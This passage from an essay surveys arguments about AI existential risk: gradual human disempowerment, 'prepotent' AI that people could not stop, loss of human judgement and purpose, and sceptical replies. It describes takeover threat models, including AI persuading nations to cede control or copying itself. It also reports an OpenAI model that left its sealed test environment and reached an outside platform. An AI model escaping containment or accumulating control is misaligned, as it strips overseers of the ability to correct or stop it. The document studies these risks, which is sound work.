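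The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe the authorities or cooperate with one another. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under conditions they were not prepared for. Governments have too many troubles at home to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

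This story's statistics are assumptions rather than forecasts, but it shows well why the last event might be a poor guide to the cause. An investigator who looked only at the cyberattack would miss the loss of trust that kept people from coping with it. Kasirzadeh concludes that researchers should study social harms and existential risks together, although some critics of existential risk would rather prioritize present harms for their own sake.

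Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weak evidence that the damage would be irreversible, since the world economy did not collapse permanently. Some communities might also survive and rebuild, so the scenario is a stronger argument for the risk of a global catastrophe than for that of an existential one.

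She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is real, and that a model without it would be simpler but less accurate. She proposes computer simulations and a network of monitoring bodies that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Until someone builds such simulations and specifies the thresholds, the hypothesis will be difficult to test, and it could seem to explain almost any series of harmful events.

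### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in breakdown, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which the economy may grow and crime may fall while people lose their influence over society. In their scenario, no AI has to plan a takeover, and AI abilities don't have to improve suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so they would fail if they neglected human needs entirely. In their view, the second reason matters more than we tend to notice, because no society has ever done without human labour and thought. If AI could supply both more cheaply, the need for people would shrink, and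 votes and purchases would lose much of their influence.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' pay equals about 60% of its output. Businesses make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI might compete with workers at nearly everything. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. Any company that insisted on human decisions would be at a disadvantage against faster rivals. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to take over.

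Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps through investments or a state income, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The example suggests that owners can lose influence when the source of wealth changes. It supports claims of relative disempowerment better than claims of absolute disempowerment, because losing influence to a new class is quite different from being unable to buy food.

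**Culture.** Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but one that ruins the people who hold it eventually has no one left to spread it. AI that creates and passes on ideas could remove this limit. An early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models could easily be led into similar behaviour. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress the character, so the episode is also an example of people noticing and correcting a problem.

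Human culture might flourish and still lose influence. Many Indigenous peoples in North America have used modern tools to produce more elaborate art and share their knowledge more widely, but they remain marginal in the states where they live. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could become similarly marginal beside a much larger culture run by AI.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives these groups some power over them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to apply a cruel rule. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so has less need to please its citizens. AI could also do the work of police and soldiers, and could draft laws too complicated for people to follow. Elections might continue but have little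 effect on what the government did.

The comparison with rentier states supports the claim that governments listen less to people they don't need. It cannot show that people would lose their influence permanently, because oil states still depend on human soldiers and officials. That claim depends on the prediction that AI would replace soldiers and officials too.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar decline inside institutions, in a future where AI has general abilities. Officials come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and delegate more decisions to AI. People then get out of practice at making such decisions, until they can no longer challenge the results. The early steps are easy to believe, but the last is less certain, because an institution could train people again unless competition or its own dependence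 on AI made that too difficult.

### Whether people would notice and push back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can do harm as easily as it can keep them in check. Governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

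Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

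Not all of the historical examples support the objection. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, and industrialization went ahead. Kasirzadeh's surveillance example includes resistance, but only as a trigger for more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to make rebellion harder, and companies to use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public. The objection still exposes a gap in both arguments, which show that resistance might fail but give no way to estimate how often it would.

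Differences between countries also make it harder to claim that disempowerment would be global. Jedlička notes that the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and that China's ruling party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Some countries might therefore keep people in charge for much longer than others. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these countries would fall behind economically and militarily. Like the argument about a race, this concern depends on how much of an advantage a country gains by removing people from decisions.

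Jedlička is not entirely reassured by the prospect of resistance, because the struggle between people who depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it could itself be violent. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society that people bring about because they expect vastly more powerful AI. This break could happen before such AI arrives.

People would also have to notice the change early enough to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control could slip away in steps too small to detect until people had already given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the share of popular culture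 that people create. These measures would be useful warnings, but none of them marks the point of no return, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question.

Gradual loss of control is hard to prevent because people want the technology that starts it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats it as an unintended result of many agents' actions, and notes that people may welcome AI with general abilities for the good it can do. Much of the protection would then have to come later, through managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues add that limits on AI will be hardest to enforce where they reduce profits most.

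Kulveit and colleagues call a future in which people are comfortable but have little say "existential", though some readers will find the word too strong. They argue that humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards its own ends, which is a loss of potential in Ord's sense. They also think it could lead to extinction, because people need a great many resources and would have no power to secure them. Sienicki and Sienicki usefully distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they have lost it for good. Evidence that AI is making more decisions bears on people's current influence, but a claim of existential catastrophe also needs evidence about how likely the loss is to be permanent.

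### AI that humanity could not stop together

People in a race could avoid disaster by agreeing, but Critch and Krueger consider what happens when agreement comes too late. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. The term covers a single machine, a large collection of simple programs or anything in between.

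AI could be prepotent without being superintelligent. It might do science and engineering better than all human experts combined, but it might instead copy itself and use up resources too quickly for people to respond, as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal. It might also persuade nations to hand over control of their resources, suddenly or little by little. Gradual disempowerment could end in prepotence through a slow handover of this kind.

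Critch and Krueger argue that such technology would endanger human life because people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, whereas machines can work on the sea floor or on Mars. Most ways of transforming the Earth without regard for those limits would eventually kill us. The argument has the same weakness as MIRI's claim about the range of possible goals, because developers would not choose a transformation at random. Critch and Krueger accept this and say the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. They don't estimate how much would be enough, and their stated aim is to guide research, not to show that extinction is likely.

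Safety efforts could fail even if every developer were careful. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability. Another group publishes a program that supplies this ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. The combination is prepotent, although neither group built it or tested its safety. They also expect any successful AI to multiply, because its makers will want to sell copies and competitors will want to imitate it. Research on making one system obey one person would then leave out much of the problem.

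Critch and Krueger give evidence on both sides of whether people would coordinate well enough. In the First World War, generals used old tactics against machine guns and poison gas, with terrible loss of life. But in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The ozone layer deteriorated slowly enough to allow that delay, but with prepotent AI, governments would have to agree before anyone deployed it.

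## The case that AI threatens what human beings are

The ontological worry is that AI would change people themselves, as well as take away their influence over society. The idea comes from philosophers who wrote about technology in general in the decades after the Second World War, when people feared the nuclear bomb more than any other invention.

### Heidegger, Anders and Jonas

The philosopher Martin Heidegger held that the main threat from technology is what it does to human nature, not "potentially lethal machines". Hecker's Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), uses this idea to criticise modern research on existential risk.

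Heidegger argued that modern technology is more fundamentally a way of seeing the world than a collection of machines. This way of seeing, which he called "Enframing", makes everything look like "standing reserve", or stock waiting for someone to use it. For example, an old wooden bridge still let people see the Rhine as a river, but a hydroelectric plant makes the Rhine appear as a supplier of water power. The river does supply power, but Heidegger saw a danger that people would forget there was ever any other way to see it.

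Eventually people would see themselves in the same way. Heidegger noticed that his contemporaries already spoke of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. He feared that people would keep only "calculative" thinking, or working out how to get results from given conditions, and lose "meditative" thinking, or reflecting on what things mean and what the results are for. So he wrote that an "uncanny change in the world" would be under way even if the hydrogen bombs never exploded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Heidegger worried less about physical destruction than about the "devastation that would result if technology solved all our problems".

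Heidegger's theory has serious faults. He supported the Nazi regime, and he later described mechanised agriculture as "essentially the same" as the extermination camps. Hecker suggests he meant only that both grew out of the same way of seeing, not that they were equally wrong. Even on that reading, the theory gives little help in telling a terrible harm from a minor one. Heidegger also showed almost no interest in whether humanity survived, although extinction would end meditative thinking too.

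Günther Anders, one of Heidegger's students, feared both kinds of loss. He campaigned against nuclear weapons, and in 1956 he published a book on the obsolescence of the human being. Its main idea is "Promethean shame", the inferiority people feel beside their own products. People think of a machine as a neutral tool, so when something goes wrong they blame whoever designed or used it. The machine always seems capable of perfection, and the human always seems to be the faulty part. In Anders's version of the Greek myth, the wings could have conquered the skies if they could have dropped Icarus as ballast. He thought people had even begun to feel ashamed of being born rather than made.

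Hans Jonas, who studied under Heidegger, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people may risk their own lives, but nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Applied to AI, this rule would forbid any project that might kill everyone, or leave everyone alive but no longer fully human, however large the expected benefits. To apply the part about essence, someone has to say what the essence of humanity is.

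### How existential risk studies set the question aside

Hecker argues that researchers on existential risk have largely ignored these problems. They usually describe a dangerous technology as "dual-use", meaning that people can use it for good or ill. On that view the only question is how to control the technology, not what living with it does to its users. Researchers also have a reason to postpone these problems, since a loss of meditative thinking seems minor next to the death of everyone. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, makes a similar complaint about how the field uses the word "existential". Researchers use it to mean that all human existence is at stake, and ignore the existentialist philosophers, who used it to describe what it is like to live a finite life without guarantees.

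Hecker's deeper criticism is that researchers in the field want to save humanity, but their reasoning leaves them unable to say what humanity is. They judge the future by what technology could achieve. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, for instance, extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity. By that standard, humans are one of many arrangements of matter that might have valuable experiences, and there is no reason to preserve humans in particular.

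In AI safety research, Yudkowsky has described a superintelligence that could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. To make it spare people, its designers would first have to specify which patterns of atoms count as people. Hecker thinks the concept "human being" is too imprecise for this. The concept makes sense from the point of view of everyday human life, which an AI would not automatically share. Designers would have to align an AI's picture of what exists with ours before they could align its values.

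Researchers could reply that their immediate aim, keeping humanity alive, is clear, and that what people should become can wait until somebody can remake them. Hecker calls this a red herring because the habit of treating everything as adjustable is already having an effect. The reply is stronger than Hecker allows, since a doctor can save a patient without a theory of what a person is, and people use many imprecise concepts successfully. Hecker's criticism is more convincing about long-term plans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both hope that a benevolent superintelligence could end the period of danger, but people would then live in a world that Hecker expects to be "post-human", so a plan to save humanity this way needs some account of what humanity is.

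The ontological position is easier to assess as four separate claims, because AI could cause each loss in a different way and without causing the others.

### Loss of unique standing

In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had placed humans among the animals, and Freud's own work suggested that the conscious mind does not control itself. In *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, argue that AI is a fourth wound. People have long assumed that nothing is more intelligent than they are, but AI now does many of the things that seemed to prove it, such as playing Go, composing music and predicting the structure of proteins. The argument concerns what minds can do, so it does not depend on whether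 AI is conscious.

This loss comes from people being compared with AI. A doctor whose patients check every diagnosis against a machine may know as much medicine as before but will have lost some authority. Cambria and colleagues point out that intelligence supports people's sense of their own worth and their claim to lead others. They imagine a world in which AI reliably outperforms people at everything from science to ethical deliberation, and ask what would then set humans apart.

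Chesterman asks what would happen to the law. Most legal systems treat people as legal persons simply because they are human, but judges who have to justify limiting personhood to humans may appeal to people's abilities. American courts have refused to recognise chimpanzees as legal persons on the ground that rights come with duties, which chimpanzees cannot bear. Critics replied that infants and people in comas cannot bear duties either, yet they remain legal persons. A machine that could reason and answer for its actions would make the courts' argument even harder to defend, because it might be better able to bear duties than some humans are.

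Chesterman does not think the law should recognise AI systems as persons now, since he sees no evidence that they are conscious. States could also pass laws that reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions. He worries more that humans might lose the power to decide who counts as a legal person. Humans have always made that decision, often unjustly. If a superintelligence took over that role, it would decide whether to recognise humans as legal persons.

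On its own, this is the least alarming of the four claims. Laws that protect people because they are human can survive even if something else proves more intelligent. The people with the most to lose are those whose position depends on outperforming others, such as experts. If machines gained the power to decide who counts as a person, humans' loss of control would be a much bigger problem than their hurt pride.

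### Loss of judgement and autonomy

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits makes a simple version of the second claim in *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American. He argues that as people let algorithms make their daily judgements, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, they get less practice and become worse at making them. Recommendation systems also reduce chance discoveries, which people often value. And if chatbots end student essays, teachers will lose an important way of teaching critical thinking. Eisikovits concludes that these changes would leave humanity "not dead but diminished".

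Eisikovits also dismissed AI takeover as science fiction, partly because the AI of the time carried out specific tasks and could not make broad judgements or plans. That description is now out of date, but his argument about practice does not depend on it. Better AI strengthens that argument, because people have more reason to delegate to a system that is usually right.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, has made a similar argument about moral skills. People learn to act well partly by dealing with difficult cases, so carers or soldiers who leave those cases to machines may never learn. Vallor calls this "moral deskilling". The lack of skill would be hard to notice from outside, since the machine's decisions might be good.

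Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, extends the argument to humanity as a whole, building on the idea of gradual disempowerment. As AI outcompetes people in one area after another, Krook expects a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense to rely on humans for decisions, creative work, social care or even leadership. People would then lose the skills they had stopped using. Krook argues that critical thinking and care for others are not fixed in us, whereas many discussions assume that humans will keep their abilities as AI acquires them. Krook concludes that the greatest danger is that humans will become more like machines.

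People can lose a skill without losing their autonomy, however. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may lose the ability to read a map but still chooses where to go. Autonomy is at greater risk when people let a machine choose their goals, or when they can no longer tell whether its advice is good. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) say in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that the real risk is the gradual surrender of critical thinking. Critical thinking matters more than most skills because people need it to decide what else they can safely delegate.

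Delegation can also develop new skills. Cambria and colleagues expect that some people will get better at checking AI's work and coordinating several tools, while others will trust the tools too much and lose expertise. Much depends on which decisions people hand over and how. Studies of skill loss can test the early steps of Krook's argument, but they cannot easily confirm its claim that the decline would be irrevocable. As with officials who get out of practice, the loss would be permanent only if nobody could retrain people.

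### Loss of purpose

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed the term "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it as a loss of meaning among people who survive and prosper. It would arise if AI became better than humans at every activity that people find meaningful, including art and research. This could happen without anyone losing any ability, as when a composer writes music as good as ever but no longer sees any point in it.

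Whether an activity would still have a point depends on why someone does it. A researcher who wants to cure a disease cares mainly that somebody finds the cure. If AI will find it sooner, the researcher's work may add nothing. Other activities are worthwhile because a particular person does them. People still enjoy playing chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades, and parents don't usually want a better substitute to raise their children. The risk Yampolskiy describes is therefore greatest for people who find meaning in being needed. There could be very many of them, since many careers offer that kind of meaning.

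Grey and Segerie suggest that society might limit AI artificially so that people still had something useful to do, or that people might find new purposes in working with it. They doubt whether a purpose preserved by such limits would feel authentic. A doctor might take little satisfaction in treating patients whom a machine would have treated better, if the machine was held back only to keep doctors busy. Sports show that people can care deeply about goals that depend on artificial rules, but limiting AI in medicine or science would harm people in a way that the rules of football do not.

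Heidegger's fear of a world without problems is also easiest to understand here. Ikigai risk could result from AI doing exactly what people hoped it would do, so making AI safer in the usual sense would not remove it.

### Loss of control over who we become

People have always changed without fully controlling how, and the fourth claim is that technology could take away much of the control they do have. The writer C. S. Lewis argued in 1943 that each new power over nature is also a power over people, and that human nature will be the last part of nature to come under human control. Once people can alter even their own deepest motives, those motives can no longer serve as a fixed guide to which alterations to make, and Lewis asked who would then have won the struggle to control nature.

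Hecker finds signs of this in research on misuse by small groups, where some researchers take the technology as given and consider how to make people less dangerous. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance. The astronomer Martin Rees has foreseen pressure to identify potential criminals by their biology and intervene before they offend. The ethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have considered using drugs or genetic changes to improve people's moral character. Anders would have recognised this as Promethean shame, because people would be adapting themselves to their machines.

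These proposals respond to a real danger, and they show that dangerous technology creates pressure to change people, though not that people will give in to it. Everyday AI might change people less noticeably. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane take up the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's idea of "algorithmic governmentality", in which people's decisions come to match the predictions that computers make about them. For example, a recommendation system predicts what someone will like from what they liked before. If it shows them little besides what it predicts they will like, their tastes may come to fit the prediction. This can happen without anyone choosing it, and the person may feel entirely free.

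"Existentialist risk" is distinct from this loss of control. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen use the term for a danger that arises from the freedom of AI. According to Blackman's summary in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast interview with them, they argue that anyone who creates an artificial general intelligence also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values it was given. If they are right, nobody can guarantee that such an AI will stay aligned.

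Existentialist risk is therefore a form of misalignment, and it could arise even if humans did not change. Like the ontological worry, it concerns a freedom that existentialists prize, which is people's freedom to decide what they value and so who they will be. Tubert and Tiehen warn that AI may gain that freedom, while Lewis and Anders feared that people would lose it, and either could happen without the other.

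### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to protecting humanity in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of workers in the industrial age (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The new letter opens with humanity's choice between building another Tower of Babel and building a city in which God and people live together (Piro, *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, 2026). Leo warns of "new forms of dehumanisation" and says that people have an urgent duty "to remain profoundly human" (LaPresse, 2026).

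Leo considers technology not "inherently evil" but "never neutral" because, as Piro reports, it takes on the characteristics of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. Heidegger also denied that technology was neutral, but he traced the problem to a way of seeing that nobody controls. He thought that no group of politicians, scientists or business leaders could direct the course of the atomic age. Leo instead holds identifiable people responsible, which implies that they can do something about the problem.

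The encyclical also responds to Promethean shame. In *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) asks people to accept human limitations as "a natural and positive reality". Catholic Climate Covenant's *Summary* (2026) lists limitations, vulnerability and relationships as authentic expressions of humanity. If being limited and needing others is part of being human, a machine without those limits is not a better version of a person.

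For someone who shares Leo's faith, human worth is a gift from God, so a more intelligent machine cannot take it away. That largely settles the question of standing, but not the other three, because people can keep their full dignity and still lose their judgement, their purpose or control over how they change. This may be why Leo speaks of remaining human as a duty. People who do not share his faith can agree with much of what he says about limits and responsibility, but they need another account of where human worth comes from.

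### Whether earlier blows to human pride are a good guide

Cambria and colleagues explain the ontological worry with historical examples that also provide one of the best reasons to doubt it. The Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633, and in 1860 the Bishop of Oxford ridiculed Darwin's theory for what it implied about human dignity. Many people believed that morality and social order depended on humanity's special place. Yet societies came to accept both men's ideas, and people went on thinking, working and caring for one another. Cambria and colleagues say that resistance to such ideas has usually given way to gradual acceptance. They argue that human dignity does not have to rest on being the most intelligent, and they expect people could also adapt to AI by valuing wisdom, empathy and cooperation more and raw mental performance less.

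They also give reasons why AI might be harder to absorb. Intelligence matters more to most people's sense of who they are than the Earth's position does. People had to study astronomy or biology to appreciate the significance of the earlier discoveries, but they encounter AI every day at work and at home. Most importantly, the earlier revolutions mainly changed what people believed, while AI also changes what they do, because it can take over their decisions.

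The history of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud is good evidence that people can stop believing they are unique without falling into despair or lawlessness, which weakens the claim that AI threatens human standing. It is little help in assessing the claims about judgement, purpose and control, because none of the three gave people a machine that could do their thinking for them. Earlier technologies that replaced human skills would be a better comparison for those claims, though none of them could replace so many skills at once.

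### Whether humans have an essence to lose

Another objection is that AI cannot destroy the human essence because there is no such thing. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* presents existentialist thought as denying that any fixed nature or historical purpose governs human life, so people have to make sense of their lives without one. The chapter also draws on Michel Foucault and others to argue that, since the nineteenth century, the supposed human norm has been white, able-bodied and economically productive, and that societies have neglected or killed people who did not fit it. A campaign to defend the human essence from AI might revive old arguments about who possesses it.

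The ontological position has to be about qualities that people can lose, so a fixed human essence would be a problem for it. If people needed some quality to be human, AI could not take it from them while they remained human. Krook's argument depends on the claim that critical thinking and care are not permanently built into us. Heidegger also wrote of a human nature that people could surrender.

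Defenders can therefore drop the word "essence" and name the abilities they want to protect. Eisikovits's argument requires only that people are better off if they can make their own judgements, and Yampolskiy's worry requires only that people need a purpose. Even the existentialist objection leaves room for concern. If people have no fixed nature, they must decide for themselves how to live, and existentialists would have more reason than most to object if AI weakened that ability.

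Without an essence, defenders of this reply cannot show that a change is bad merely by showing that it makes people different. They have to say which abilities matter and why, and people will disagree. Some will think that losing the ability to choose films or write essays unaided is no great loss. Jonas's rule also becomes harder to apply. It forbids any gamble with the human essence, but a rule against any gamble with any valued ability would be far too strict, because almost every new technology would break it.

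### Whether the change might be welcome

Some people hope that technology will change what humans are. Bostrom regards ageing and death as problems that people might overcome by becoming more than human, whereas Leo thinks people should accept their limitations. In Bostrom's view, a rule that preserved human nature as it is would also preserve a great deal of suffering.

One reply, in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, is that human beings care for one another partly because they are fragile and depend on others, and that this care has helped people survive disasters. The writers accept that technology can help people live together better, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they see no obligation to go beyond being human. They would rather improve democratic institutions than alter people so that they behave well. Their argument shows that there are other ways to make the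 future safer, but not that someone who wants a longer life or a better memory is making a mistake.

A stronger reply is that people who welcome enhancement usually have in mind something quite different from the deskilling that Eisikovits and Krook fear. Enhancement is supposed to give people greater abilities that they have chosen, whereas deskilling would leave them with fewer abilities through a series of small conveniences whose combined effect nobody had considered. Supporters of enhancement can consistently oppose deskilling, and may have a particular reason to, because people need good judgement to choose their enhancements well.

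The harder case is a population that has given up judgement and useful work and is content. Neither its contentment nor the discomfort of people today would settle whether the change was good. People who never learned to think for themselves might not know what they were missing. But someone from an earlier century might find modern life impoverished because so few people now pray, farm or know long poems by heart, and most modern people would not want to go back. A critic who says the contented population has lost something has to argue that judgement or purpose is good for people whether or not they want it. Many philosophers believe this, but it is a claim about what makes a life go well, and no discovery about AI could establish it. Whether such a loss would count as an existential catastrophe is a separate question.

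## The case that existential risk claims are weak or misdirected

Many critics agree that AI is dangerous but think researchers and politicians are worrying about the wrong dangers. They have mostly made their case in newspapers, blogs and interviews, which rarely leave room for a detailed argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the premises of what they consider the three most popular arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human failings, and that people will have many chances to intervene. They conclude that none of the three is a good reason to neglect existential risk, by which they mean only extinction. Readers can check their reasoning, but they are not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development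 in 2023.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) gives a longer list of sceptical arguments. It distinguishes sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent, from deniers, who dismiss it altogether. It also sorts the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it is more useful for finding objections than for finding defences of them. Many of the arguments assume that superintelligence is centuries away, which rapid progress in AI has made much harder to defend.

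### Distraction from present harms

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Another version concerns poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether extinction should count as the most important risk, and asks whose livelihoods are at stake when wealthy countries decide that it does.

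Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

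For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, and it probably increased both the investment and the fear. Politicians have not ignored present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is fixed, since worrying about one danger of AI can lead people to consider others. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias from training data would reduce a present harm but might do nothing to prevent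 an AI takeover.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact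 would be.

Headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they made participants think AI was more capable of causing those harms too, by 0.18 points. In the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

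One result gives sceptics some support. In the second study, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third study found no such effect.

A sceptic can also reply that the experiments measured the wrong kind of attention. Participants could rate every risk highly, but legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. Even if concern about present harms hasn't fallen, it might have grown faster without competition from talk of extinction. This is a fair reply, but it needs evidence, such as grants or bills that were passed over in favour of work on extinction risk.

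Even if concern about extinction does distract from other problems, that would not show that the risk of extinction is small. A 10% risk would justify neglecting many other problems to reduce it, while a one-in-a-billion risk would justify almost no distraction. The distraction argument therefore depends on a judgement about the probability of extinction, but offers no support for that judgement.

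### Human failings as the real danger

Other critics say that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy, malicious or too ready to believe the hype about it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "argument from human frailty" and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. AI could pose an existential risk only in combination with human failings.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
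3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

An OpenAI model that was supposed to stay in a sealed test environment reached Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing data and models. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) disputes news reports that the model had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could also have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, the company needed better security, not a theory about the goals of superintelligent machines.

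Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they don't think this makes research on takeover unnecessary. To know which failings matter most, someone has to study how a takeover might happen. They also doubt that human failings are always to blame, because, as Critch and Krueger argued, the work of several careful groups can be dangerous in combination. A defender could call that a failure to coordinate, but if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the first premise is equally true of any other technology.

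Swoboda and colleagues also object that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. They point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another eminent AI researcher, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and they take this as a reason to doubt that humanity can reliably identify and manage the risks.

A sceptic can fall back on the more modest claim that better security, stricter testing and clearer legal responsibility should come first, because they would help against criminals, accidents and rogue AI alike. Swoboda and colleagues' reply does not rule this out. The claim would fail only if such measures stopped working on more capable systems, which is what Carlsmith and MIRI expect. The OpenAI incident is evidence for both sides. Lax security explains how the model got out, but not why it used the opportunity, which is the question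 that mainly interests people who worry about misalignment.

### Many chances to intervene

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one." In a 2023 essay, Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. It would therefore have as much reason to preserve us as we have to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen, at least until someone had automated the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and then turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

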